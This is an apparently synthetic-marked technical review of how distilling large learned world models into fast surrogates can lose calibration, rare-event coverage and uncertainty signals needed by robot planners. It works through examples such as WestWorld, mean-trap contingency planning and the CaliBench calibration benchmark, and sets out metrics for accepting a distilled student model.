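# Safety properties lost when large world models are distilled into fast surrogates

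## World models, planners and fast surrogates

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, given its current state and an action. A robot can use one to simulate an action before taking it. A planner generates sequences of actions, scores them using the world model's predictions and picks one. A single decision can require thousands of predictions, and many large world models are too slow to make that many. In those cases, engineers use a fast surrogate, which is any model that approximates a slower one with less computation. A common way to make a surrogate is distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to copy the outputs of a large one (the teacher).

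A surrogate can match its teacher's average accuracy and still be less reliable about danger. Average error shows little about whether predicted probabilities match real frequencies, whether the model still produces rare but serious outcomes, or whether its output gives any warning in a situation unlike its training data. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety. They give the hypothetical example of a robot approaching a half-hidden obstacle. Its internal state loses track of the obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. A delay in execution then leaves too little time to stop. The failure combines a bad prediction with a late reaction. A faster model helps the robot react sooner but may make its predictions worse.

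### What a world model predicts

Control engineers have used predictive models to guide decisions since the 1960s and 1970s, mostly with equations they wrote by hand, as Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues recount in *stable-worldmodel* (2026). The modern versions learn from recorded data instead. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write the general form as a probability distribution:

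$$P(\text{next state},\ \text{next observation},\ \text{reward} \mid \text{present state},\ \text{action})$$

The bar means "given", and the reward is a number that measures how well the action served the task. Many working models output less than this. Some give a single next state without probabilities, so there is nothing to calibrate.

The main kinds of world model differ in what they predict. Trajectory models predict sensor readings such as joint angles and velocities, so an engineer can check a prediction in physical units. Latent models start from camera images, which have far too many pixels to predict without heavy computation. An encoder network compresses each image into a latent state, and a predictor network computes the next latent state from the current one and an action. The amount of compression varies widely. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model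 built on features from a pretrained vision network, which represents each image as 196 patches of 384 numbers each. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model that uses 192 numbers for the whole image. Video models predict the future frames themselves, often by diffusion, a method that starts from random noise and refines it over several passes through the network.

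Any of these can lose something relevant to safety before anyone distils it. *Towards Safe World Models* lists the typical omissions: a latent state may drop a hazard without anyone being able to tell, a model that learns only what affects the reward may leave out facts that bear on safety, and realistic video may hide wrong physics. The training loss matters too. Zhou and colleagues trained DINO-WM to minimise squared error, and the best single prediction under squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, so if a block might tip left or right, the best prediction is a block that does neither.

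### One planning step

Model-predictive control (MPC) means planning a short way ahead, carrying out the first action or first few actions, then planning again from the new state. Replanning corrects errors because each new plan starts from the system's actual state. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared replanning with executing one plan without revising it. Replanning raised the success rate from 80% to 98% in a maze and from 74% to 96% in a task with a wall and a door, but only from 86% to 90% in PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position.

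Within MPC, something has to search for the plan. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is one widely used method, and Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *WestWorld*, give the version they ran on a four-legged robot. The controller keeps a nominal plan $\mu_0, \dots, \mu_{H-1}$, with one action for each of the next $H$ steps, the planning horizon. It makes $N$ copies and adds random noise to every action in each copy. For each copy $n$ the world model predicts the resulting states step after step, which makes one rollout, and the controller adds up a cost $L^{(n)}$ along the way. For the walking robot the cost measures distance from a desired pose and gait. Every copy then receives a weight,

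$$w^{(n)} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{L^{(n)} - L_{\min}}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $L_{\min}$ is the lowest cost in the batch and the temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights favour cheap rollouts. The weights sum to one. The new plan is the weighted average of all the copies. The robot executes its first action, and the cycle starts again.

Predicted costs strongly affect the action the planner chooses. If three rollouts have costs of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, and $\lambda = 0.1$, the value Wang and colleagues used on their robot, their weights are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%, so the third rollout has almost no effect. But if the third rollout would actually end in a fall, and a surrogate misses the fall and predicts a cost of 0.9, its weight rises to 67% and the robot mostly follows the actions that lead to the fall. Researchers call this model exploitation, the tendency of the search to favour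 actions whose outcomes the model wrongly predicts to be good. It can happen even when the surrogate's average error is small, because underestimating the cost of one candidate is enough.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) also samples many action sequences and scores them with the model, but it keeps only a fixed number of the best-scoring ones, called elites. It then fits a new sampling distribution to the elites and repeats the process. *LeWorldModel* sampled 300 sequences and kept 30 in each round, for up to 30 rounds per plan.

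### How many predictions one decision takes

TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) is a latent world model with an MPPI planner. To choose each action, the planner samples 512 action sequences, looks three steps ahead and repeats the search six times, which takes 512 × 6 × 3 = 9,216 one-step predictions. For bodies with 20 or more action dimensions, it adds two more rounds, for a total of 12,288.

*Back to the Features* (2025) lists the planning settings for DINO-WM on PushT: 300 sequences, 30 rounds and five model steps, which makes 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 predictions per plan. Each model step covers five actions, and the standard set-up carries out all 25 planned actions before planning again, so DINO-WM makes 1,800 predictions per action. The gap with TD-MPC2 is therefore smaller than it looks, but this is because DINO-WM takes 25 actions without correction. A faster model would let the same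 hardware replan more often, which is a real safety argument for surrogates.

Graphics processors handle many sequences in parallel, so the raw count of passes overstates the waiting time. The steps within a rollout and the rounds of search must still run one after another, which takes at least 18 consecutive passes for TD-MPC2 and 150 for DINO-WM. Zhou and colleagues measured 53 seconds for one DINO-WM plan on an NVIDIA A6000 card, using only 100 sequences and ten rounds, a ninth of the rollouts in the PushT setting. A predictor that generates each step by repeated refinement needs several passes per step. With four refinement passes per step, the planner in *Qantara* (2026) runs 300 × 5 × 4 = 6,000 passes in each round, or 180,000 for a 30-round plan on PushT.

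Planning has become much faster during 2026, and copying large models into small ones accounts for only part of the gain. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) reports that planning with V-JEPA 2-AC, a latent world model from Meta, took 25,600 model evaluations and 1.6 seconds per decision on a benchmark of long manipulation tasks. A planner that proposes its own subgoals needed 1,430 evaluations and 0.12 seconds on the same tasks, and succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 12% for V-JEPA 2-AC. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) completes whole plans in roughly 10 to 17 milliseconds on simple simulated tasks. When speed is the goal, it therefore makes sense to look at the search before shrinking the model. A surrogate is still the obvious choice where the model itself is the bottleneck or the control loop is very fast.

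### Ways to get a fast surrogate

In distillation, the student trains on the teacher's outputs instead of, or as well as, real data. A teacher can supply more information than a recording, which shows only what happened, because a teacher with probabilistic outputs gives a probability for each outcome it predicts as possible. In principle, distillation could therefore transfer good probabilities along with good predictions, but it can transfer the teacher's mistakes just as easily.

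The most direct form of distillation trains a smaller student network, with fewer or narrower layers. For diffusion models and similar generators, engineers can also train a student to produce in one or a few sampling steps what the teacher produces in many. With *Qantara*'s PushT settings, using one pass per step instead of four would reduce the number of passes from 180,000 to 45,000.

Lowering a model's numerical precision means storing its numbers in fewer bits. This rounds the numbers in the existing network rather than training a student on a teacher's outputs, so it is not distillation. But it raises the same question, because the planner searches a slightly different model from the one the engineers tested. *Planners Exploit Deterministic Error* (2026) reports that planners do exploit the rounding error.

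Training a compact model from scratch is an alternative to all of these. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. The DINO-WM predictor is only slightly larger, at about 19 million parameters. The speed comes mainly from encoding each image with about 200 times fewer tokens (the units that the network processes), so "large" in this field is better understood as the amount of computation per prediction than as the number of parameters. A model trained without a teacher cannot lose anything in distillation, but whoever approves it for use has to ask the same questions about probabilities, rare events and warnings.

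### Two kinds of uncertainty and three safety properties

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment. For example, a foot on loose gravel sometimes slips and sometimes holds, and more data would not settle which will happen. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, as when a robot that has only walked on dry floors steps onto ice, and more data could reduce it. The two call for different responses. A planner can weigh a known chance of slipping against the benefit of a shorter route, but on unfamiliar ice it is sensible not to rely on the model's predictions and to slow down or stop.

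A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often events occur. If a calibrated model gives a 10% chance of slipping on each of a thousand trips along a route, the robot slips on about a hundred of them. A student that has become overconfident might give 2% for the same trips, and a planner that compares risks would then choose that route too often.

Rare-event coverage means that the model still produces unlikely but important outcomes at about the right frequency. Watching a few rollouts won't reveal the loss of this coverage. Suppose a fall has a 1% chance in each rollout, and a planner draws 30 independent rollouts per decision from a perfect probabilistic model. No fall appears in 74% of decisions. If a student halves the chance of a fall, that figure rises to 86%, which looks much the same to an observer even though the student produces half as many falls.

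Disagreement within an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task, measures epistemic uncertainty and often provides a usable signal that a model's predictions are unreliable. Hansen and colleagues use five networks to estimate long-term reward in TD-MPC2, and in one set of experiments they penalise plans on which the estimates vary widely. These networks hold about 3.2 million of the default model's 5.4 million parameters, so they are the natural thing to cut for speed. Keeping only one would remove the disagreement signal, possibly with little change in average accuracy.

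### WestWorld: from teacher to walking robot

WestWorld (Wang, Kong and colleagues, ICML 2026) is an example of the whole sequence, from a large trajectory model (the teacher) to a distilled student that controls hardware. The teacher learned from 89 robotic environments, 80 of them simulated and nine from recordings of real robot arms. It takes up to 50 past time steps and a sequence of intended actions, and predicts up to 100 future steps in a single pass. For every sensor channel, it divides the range of values into 256 bins and outputs a probability for each bin. These probabilities are useful for safety because someone could compare them with what actually happens.

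The target was a Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, with MPPI running at 90 Hz. At that rate the controller has about 11 milliseconds per decision to score 30 action sequences over a horizon of 40 steps, or 1,200 predicted states. Wang and colleagues timed the teacher at 138 milliseconds for a 30-step prediction and 160 milliseconds for 50 steps, which is twelve to fourteen times the time available. The comparison is rough, but the differences in setup are unlikely to close a gap of that size. Wang and colleagues timed batches of four sequences rather than 30, with 78 sensor channels where the Go1 state has 37 numbers. They used an RTX A6000 workstation card, and there is no matching figure for the computer that drove the robot.

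A controller can also reach this rate with a physics simulator instead of a learned model. The Go1 task and its cost function follow *Real-Time Whole-Body Control of Legged Robots with Model-Predictive Path Integral Control* (Alvarez-Padilla, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which used the simulator MuJoCo. According to *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), that controller ran at 100 Hz with around 30 to 50 parallel simulations.

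For the student, Wang and colleagues cut the network from six blocks to two and kept the 256-bin output. They trained it on the teacher's own pretraining trajectories with a mixed loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.9$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$, penalises the student for assigning low probability to the bin containing the recorded value. The second, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}$, penalises it for departing from the teacher's probabilities over all 256 bins. Both are cross-entropies, so their sum equals a single cross-entropy against a blended target, nine parts recorded outcome to one part teacher. A student with unlimited capacity would match the same blend of real frequencies and teacher probabilities. If an event happens 2% of the time and the teacher assigns it zero probability, this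 ideal student would still assign it 1.8%. A two-block student has limited capacity, and the loss does not determine which of its predictions will fall short of that ideal.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on simulated Go1 data, and their choice of data deserves as much attention as the loss. They ran 100 simulated episodes of 2,000 steps and kept only the lowest-cost 10% of sampled rollouts at each step, three out of 30. For variety, they added every rollout from three further episodes. The higher-cost 90% of rollouts, where falls and stumbles would be, therefore supply only about a fifth of the training set. The validation data, used to decide when to stop training, contained only the lowest-cost 30% at each step. This selection is reasonable for learning to walk, but an MPPI planner also has to score bad candidates, and it relies on the model to identify them as bad.

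The real robot walked straight to its goal when controlled with the distilled WestWorld. Wang and colleagues put the strongest rival model, TrajWorld, through the same distillation, fine-tuning and control procedure, but with its student the robot failed to stand up and walk forward reliably. The *WestWorld* project page attributes this to inaccurate long rollouts that led the planner to choose poor actions. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of distillation. The undistilled TrajWorld already scored much lower than the undistilled WestWorld in simulated Go1 control (0.49 against 2.20), so its student may have done worse because its teacher was worse. The paper reports no real-robot results for the undistilled teachers and no simulated scores for the students, so it is unknown how much performance each student lost relative to its teacher. It also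 gives no number of trials or failure rate for the walk.

For the three safety properties, the appendix on the deployment gives no calibration figures for the student, no count of rare failures and no test of whether the student's uncertainty rises in unfamiliar conditions. It also omits the student's prediction error and latency, so the 90 Hz control rate is the only evidence of speed. The controller, as Wang and colleagues describe it, uses one predicted state per step, so the spread across the bins does not affect the cost function. The robot could therefore walk just as well on flat ground even if the student's probabilities were badly distorted. Since teacher and student share a 256-bin output, anyone with both models could compare their calibration on held-out simulated trajectories, including stumbles, without using a robot.

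## What a planner needs from its simulator, and how to measure it

Unlike the WestWorld controller, some planners use the model's probabilities, each in a particular term of its formula. An error that is harmless in one formula can cause an accident in another, so whoever approves a surrogate has to first check how the planner uses the probabilities.

Suppose a robot can cross a frozen pond or walk around it. The ice holds with probability 0.9, and crossing then has a cost of 1. Otherwise the robot falls through, at a cost of 100. The detour always has a cost of 5. The expected cost of crossing is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, so a planner that minimises expected cost takes the detour.

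### How an averaged future hides the fall

The planner might instead use a model that outputs a single future and was fitted with squared error. Suppose the state includes the robot's height, which is 0 on the ice and −1 metre after a fall. The best prediction is then the average, here −0.1 metres, as with the block that might tip left or right. If the cost function charges 100 for any height below −0.5 metres and 1 otherwise, this future costs 1, and the planner crosses. Accident costs seldom rise linearly with depth. If they did, from 1 at height 0 to 100 at −1 metre, averaging would do no harm, because the averaged future would cost 10.9, the true expected cost.

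*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) calls this the mean trap and proves that more search cannot fix it. The paper constructs two environments with the same average next state. In one, crossing always leads to that average state, from which the goal is still reachable. In the other, crossing leads to an irreversible fall with probability $p$ and to safety otherwise. A planner that knows only the average receives the same inputs in both environments, so it must act the same way in both. If an episode lasts $L$ steps and a successful crossing takes $T$, the planner loses at least $\lfloor p(L-T)/2 \rfloor$ steps across the two environments, compared with the best policy in each. With $p = 0.5$, $L = 50$ and $T = 10$, that is ten steps. A single-prediction student can therefore fall into the trap even if its teacher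 was probabilistic, and using the saved computation for a larger search won't fix the problem.

Their remedy leaves the world model (LeWorldModel) frozen and adds three components. A small sampler network adds a random offset to each predicted latent state, so repeated rollouts of one plan give different futures. They trained it on 5,000 episodes that the world model had never seen, because a model's errors on its own training data are too small and would teach the sampler too narrow a spread. A learned time-to-goal function then scores each future. It is asymmetric, assigning one step to falling in and the maximum time it allows to getting out. The third component lets the plan branch on what the robot observes along the way.

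Across nine simulated tasks, this planner succeeded 66.8% of the time, compared with 45.4% for LeWorldModel's published planner. On four tasks where the hazard was the main difficulty, it succeeded 91.4% of the time. That rate fell to 70.1% without the sampler, 63.4% without the time-to-goal function and 88.9% without branching. Adding the sampler alone to a planner that scored distance to the goal raised success by only 6.5 points, because a robot that has fallen into the hazard near the goal still scores well on distance. In a separate test, a planner with one predicted future was given 20 to 22 times more candidate plans, so that its planning time matched the full method's. Its average success rate rose from 59.6% to 61.8%, while the full method reached 81.4% on the same tasks.

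The method did badly on manipulation. In one task, where a block could fall into a pit, it succeeded 13.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the published planner, mainly because the safe route was too long for the planning horizon. The hazards were also common, with a typical crossing failing half the time. If a fall had a 10% chance of happening, the eight sampled futures used here would all miss it in 43% of cases. Chowdhury and colleagues did not distil anything, so their results show what a planner loses by using a single averaged future, but not how often distillation produces one.

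### Expected cost and limits on failure

A planner that minimises expected cost needs accurate probabilities mostly near the point where its decision changes. If the chance of a fall is $p$, crossing has an expected cost of $1 + 99p$, which equals the detour's cost at about 4%. A student that predicts 5% instead of 10% halves the predicted risk, but the robot still takes the detour. If the student predicts 3%, the robot crosses the ice. In their safety survey, Wang and colleagues call errors "decision-critical" if they change a safety-relevant choice, such as which plan ranks as safest. The tolerance for a student's error should be based on decisions like this one.

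Some planners also set a limit on the probability of failure, called a chance constraint:

$$\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}[C(a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{failure} \mid a) \le \delta,$$

where $a$ is a plan, $C$ its cost and $\delta$ the limit. *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017) applied such constraints to a partly learned model. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, built one into MPPI for a robot driving among pedestrians. Their planner adds a penalty for predicted collision probability to each rollout's cost, and discards any rollout whose probability exceeds the limit at any step.

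If the surrogate is overconfident, plans pass the check and then collide, and if it is underconfident, no plan passes and the robot freezes. Serfling and colleagues also describe a failure called probability dilution. If the model spreads a pedestrian's predicted position over a very wide area, the estimated chance of a collision at any one place can drop below the limit, and the robot drives on. Widening the surrogate's uncertainty therefore doesn't always make the robot more cautious.

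It also matters whether the limit on failure probability applies to each step or to the whole trip. A limit of 1% per step allows a 33% chance of at least one failure over 40 steps, if the steps are independent. Someone who compares a student's per-step calibration with a limit meant for the whole trip could approve a dangerous model.

### The worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) gives the standard definition:

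$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \inf_{w}\left\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - w,\, 0)\big] \right\}.$$

The planner sorts the sampled futures by cost and averages the worst fraction $\alpha$ of them. In the pond example, falls make up exactly the worst tenth of outcomes, so crossing scores 100 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

CVaR gives an outcome whose probability $p$ is below $\alpha$ a weight of $p/\alpha$ instead of $p$, as *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) shows for two possible outcomes. This partly protects against a student that underestimates risk. If the student predicts a 5% chance of falling, crossing still scores 50.5, and the robot crosses only if the prediction drops below 0.4%. But CVaR only averages the futures the student generates, so if none of them includes a fall, crossing scores 1, the same as its expected cost. *RCSP* (2026), which describes a navigation planner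 of this kind, does not claim that the planner is safe in the real environment if its model of the future is wrong.

*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) derives several bounds on one distribution's CVaR from another's. These bounds require a tight limit on how far the two distributions differ, because with costs between 1 and 100, moving 1% of the probability can change CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ by 9.9, nearly twice the cost of the detour.

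CVaR is not always the better objective, even with good futures. Chowdhury and colleagues scored plans by the worst two of eight futures and got 58.1% average success, slightly below the 60.0% from averaging all eight. Their time-to-goal function already counted a fall as taking the whole episode. In a test with the true simulator and distance-based scoring, CVaR cut falls through the ice from 17% to 4% of episodes, but it also cut success in a task with a randomly locked door from 87.5% to 55%.

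### Penalties and fallbacks

The formulas so far take the model's probabilities at face value. A penalty for epistemic uncertainty is meant for places where nobody should. *MOPO* (2020) introduced a widely used version for learning a policy from recorded data alone, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes its general form as

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $u$ measures the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the idea to real robots. A planner can use it too, by adding $\lambda u$ to each predicted cost.

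MOPO's performance guarantee requires $u$ to be at least as large as the model's true error, and working systems only approximate this. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) points out that MOPO in practice uses the largest noise level predicted by any member of its ensemble, which measures aleatoric uncertainty. This can penalise familiar gravel, where slipping is well understood, and miss unfamiliar ice if every member predicts little noise there.

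Distillation can also change the scale of $u$. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a cost of 1 for crossing, with $u = 2$ and $\lambda = 3$. The penalised cost is 7, and the robot takes the detour. If the student halves every uncertainty value, the penalised cost falls to 4 and the robot crosses, even though the student still ranks all states correctly by uncertainty. Engineers therefore need to retune $\lambda$ for each student.

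A fallback trigger hands control to a backup plan. In the version that Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, describe, the robot follows its plan only if

$$\max_{k}\ p_{\text{fail}}(z_k) < \epsilon,$$

where $z_k$ is the predicted latent state at step $k$ and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. Here the harm from a bad prediction is direct. Kim and colleagues had a robot arm tip an opaque bottle of rice in 50 trials. A world model with only camera input put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one, so a threshold of 0.2 would have let them through. With a touch sensor added, this happened once. Errors in the other direction make the robot stop for no reason, and a correct alarm is useless if it arrives after the backup plan can still work.

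The trigger can respond to epistemic uncertainty instead. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to limit the rate of errors on similar data. This threshold is specific to the model that produced the scores, so a student needs its own. The held-out data must also resemble the data seen in deployment. *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes that a safety filter can break this condition by triggering recovery actions that are missing from the held-out data.

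### What compression can remove

All of these formulas work only if the model's state still represents the hazard. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that a compressed state can keep enough information to predict average reward, or to reconstruct an image, and still discard what predicts a hazard. They cite indirect evidence that visual models waste capacity on distracting backgrounds and perform worse. This shows that a representation can serve its training objective better than it serves control, but not which features carry a physical hazard.

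Suppose half the pond's ice is thick and never breaks, and half is thin and breaks 6% of the time. A student that no longer distinguishes them predicts 3% everywhere, which is calibrated on average. At 3%, the cost of crossing is 3.97, so the robot always crosses, even though the true cost on thin ice is 6.94 and the detour is better. Changing the planner's formula cannot restore the distinction.

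Researchers can check for this kind of loss with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the hazard from the model's frozen internal representation. Kim and colleagues used one on a task in which a robot had to lift a pan before its wax overheated. With camera features, the probe was 87% accurate, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases, was only 63%, where guessing gives 50%. With infrared features, balanced accuracy was 98%. A safety filter built on the camera-only model failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. In this case the camera had captured too little about temperature, but running the same probe on teacher and student would show what the student's smaller state had dropped.

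### Measures and their blind spots

A reliability diagram groups predictions by stated probability and plots the average prediction in each group against how often the event occurred. Calibration error summarises the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\bar o_m - \bar p_m\big|,$$

where group $m$ has $n_m$ of the $N$ predictions, average prediction $\bar p_m$ and observed frequency $\bar o_m$. Suppose a student makes 9,800 correct predictions of zero risk on solid ground and 200 predictions of 2% on ice that breaks 10% of the time. Its calibration error is 0.0016. Wang and colleagues recommend separate results for each hazard, prediction horizon and level of severity, for this reason. Calibration does seem to matter to planners. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) reports that large improvements in calibration raised a planner's success rate around pedestrians,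 while small ones made no noticeable difference and lower average position error did not reliably help.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges a whole forecast distribution against the outcome $y$:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better. For a single prediction, it equals the absolute error. Unlike calibration error, CRPS rewards forecasts that separate dangerous cases from safe ones, but it barely registers rare events. If the ice breaks 1% of the time, a perfect forecast of the crossing cost scores 0.980 on average, and a forecast that has lost the fall completely scores 0.990.

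The same weakness affects the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and an outcome of 0 or 1. Chowdhury and colleagues tested their sampler at moments just before a possible fall. In a task where 1.5% of these moments led to a fall, the sampler scored 0.014, only slightly better than the 0.015 it would have scored by always predicting "no fall".

The spread-skill ratio compares how far forecasts differ from one another with how wrong their average is:

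$$\mathrm{SSR} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i^2}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\bar x_i - y_i)^2}},$$

where $s_i^2$ is the variance of the forecasts in case $i$ and $\bar x_i$ is their mean. A value below one means the forecasts are overconfident. The ratio says nothing about shape. A bell curve with the same mean and variance as the pond crossing gets a perfect score in the long run, yet it gives a cost of 100 or more a probability of about 0.13%, when the true figure is 10%. Too much spread in easy cases can also cancel too little in dangerous ones.

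To test an alarm, fix the share of safe cases in which it may go off, say 5%, and find the threshold $t$ that gives this rate. Recall is then the share of failures that it catches:

$$\text{recall} = P(u > t \mid \text{failure}), \qquad \text{where } P(u > t \mid \text{safe}) = 0.05$$

and $u$ is the warning score. Recall depends only on the order of the scores, so a student that halves every failure probability passes this test and can still break a chance constraint. It also counts alarms that come too late, unless the tester excludes them. And 5% may be far too many false alarms: at WestWorld's 90 decisions per second, it means 4.5 every second.

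For a penalty, the main question is whether high uncertainty goes with large error. Spearman's rank correlation answers it:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between case $i$'s rank by uncertainty and its rank by error, assuming no ties. A value of 1 means the two orders match. Lu and colleagues compared six uncertainty measures on simulated robots. For a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah, the standard deviation across an ensemble reached 0.82 on recorded data from other policies. They then selected policies whose success the model had overestimated most and replayed their imagined trajectories in the true simulator. The correlation dropped to 0.61. For a hopping robot it stayed at 0.79. Two of the measures had almost no correlation with error on HalfCheetah in either test. Since a planner also searches for overestimated outcomes, a score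 from ordinary test data may be too flattering. Rank correlation ignores scale as well, so it would miss the halved penalty on the pond.

### Accepting or rejecting a student

The table compares the student with both its teacher and reality. A student can match its teacher and share its mistakes, and an engineer who tests the student only against reality cannot tell whether to repair the distillation or the teacher. The last row adapts a test that Wang and colleagues propose, in which a learned model and an independent simulator or testbed evaluate the same plans from the same starting state. They also advise setting acceptance thresholds before looking at the final results.

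| What the planner relies on | Measure | Student against teacher | Both against reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | Calibration error, separately for each hazard and horizon | Difference in predicted probability for the same plans | Predicted probability against observed frequency |
| Worst outcomes | Share of sampled futures that end in failure, and CVaR | Failures that the student no longer generates | Frequency and cost of actual failures |
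| Range of outcomes | CRPS and spread-skill ratio, near hazards and elsewhere | Change in each score | Forecasts against recorded outcomes |
| Uncertainty penalty | Rank correlation, and the scale of $u$ | Same order and same scale | Uncertainty against actual error, including on plans the planner chose |
| Fallback trigger | Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate | Recall lost after setting each model's own threshold | Failures caught while the backup plan still works |
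| Final choice of plan | Unsafe plans accepted, safe plans rejected | Plans that the student accepts and the teacher rejects | Accepted plans that fail |

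## Testing and repairing the large model before distilling it

If a student underestimates the chance that the ice breaks, a different loss or a larger student will help only if the teacher predicts that chance correctly. Developers therefore have to test the teacher first, using the same tests they will later run on the student.

A student can also be right where it differs from its teacher. In *Physics-Aware Distillation of a Grid Foundation Model for Real-Time Edge Inference*, Sănduleac, Puthanpurayil and colleagues (2026) compressed a model of a power grid from 20 million parameters to 0.6 million. They measured the student's error against the true values separately from its difference from the teacher. On one of the four predicted quantities, reactive power from generators, every distilled student was more accurate than the teacher. Robots are very different from power grids, but a robot's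 student also needs both measurements, because a difference from the teacher may be an improvement.

*DreamDojo* (2026) reports a teacher baseline for a robot video model. In one-minute rollouts, the student ran at 10.81 frames per second, compared with 2.72 for the teacher, but had slightly worse quality scores. A safety baseline would also record how often each model predicts a fall or a dropped object, and how often these events really happen.

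### Dice, roulette and other known odds

Calibration is hard to test on most real hazards because their probabilities are unknown. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using nine scenes with known odds: two boards where a ball falls through pegs into bins, a ball at a fork, a walker at a junction, a double pendulum, a die, a card draw, a lottery machine and a roulette wheel. Six large video models each generated 32 videos per scene from the same first frame and prompt, changing only the random seed. A vision-language model then identified the outcome of each video, and it agreed with human labels on 152 of 162 videos.

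The benchmark separates two kinds of failure. Scorability is the share of videos with a readable outcome, such as a ball at rest in one bin. Calibration is measured on the readable videos only, by total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat p_i - p_i|,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the share of videos with outcome $i$ and $p_i$ is its true probability. Zero is a perfect match, and a model that always rolls the same face of a die scores 0.83. Even a perfect model of a fair die would score about 0.16 on average with 32 videos, because so few rolls rarely spread evenly over six faces. The benchmark's overall score subtracts this expected noise and adds a penalty for unreadable videos, so a perfect model would score about zero. The six models scored between 0.39 and 0.65.

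Of the 44 combinations of scene and model with enough readable videos to test, 28 were significantly miscalibrated. Usually the model put too much probability on a few outcomes. Google's Veo 3.1, for example, showed the die landing on the same face in all 32 videos. Some models did well on the simpler scenes with two possible outcomes, but no model produced more than three readable videos out of 32 for the pendulum.

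Roulette was an exception to the pattern. The ball should land in the green pocket 2.7% of the time, but five of the six models produced green too often, including SeeDance-2.0 in 15% of its readable videos. The sixth, HappyHorse-1.0, produced no green in 31 readable videos, but a fair wheel would also produce none in 31 spins 43% of the time. So a teacher can produce rare events too often as well as too rarely, and 32 videos are too few to check how often they occur.

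The die scene also suggests what repair would involve. The first frame shows faces 1 and 5, and the models favoured them. SeeDance-2.0 rolled a 1 in 56% of videos and a 2 in only 3%, yet it rolled a 2 in three of five videos when prompted for one. It can therefore produce a 2, but normally does so too rarely. HappyHorse-1.0 never rolled a 2, 3, 4 or 6 in 30 videos whose prompts specified a face, so it may need new training data before anyone can correct its odds.

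*Introducing CaliBench* (Sadeghi, 2026) argues that a simulator that collapses onto the most likely outcome fails to show the rare, dangerous events engineers built it to find. The benchmark supports the premise for video models that follow text prompts, but it did not test models that respond to robot actions. Sadeghi and colleagues also leave out unreadable videos, assuming that readability is unrelated to the outcome. That is plausible for dice, but if videos of collisions break up more often than videos of safe driving, leaving out the unreadable ones makes the model look safer than it is.

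### Guidance strength

Part of the miscalibration comes from a setting called classifier-free guidance. At each step of refinement, the video model makes one prediction with the prompt or action and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. In an idealised version, this changes the probability of an outcome $x$ under condition $c$ to

$$p_w(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c)\left[\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}\right]^{w-1},$$

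where $w$ is the guidance strength and $p(x)$ is the probability without the condition. At $w = 1$ nothing changes. Suppose a careful action lowers the chance of a fall from 2% to 1%. At $w = 6$, the model would generate a fall only 0.03% of the time. If a careless action raised the chance from 1% to 2%, the model would generate a fall 41% of the time. Real samplers follow this formula only roughly, but it shows why guided samples are a poor source of probabilities.

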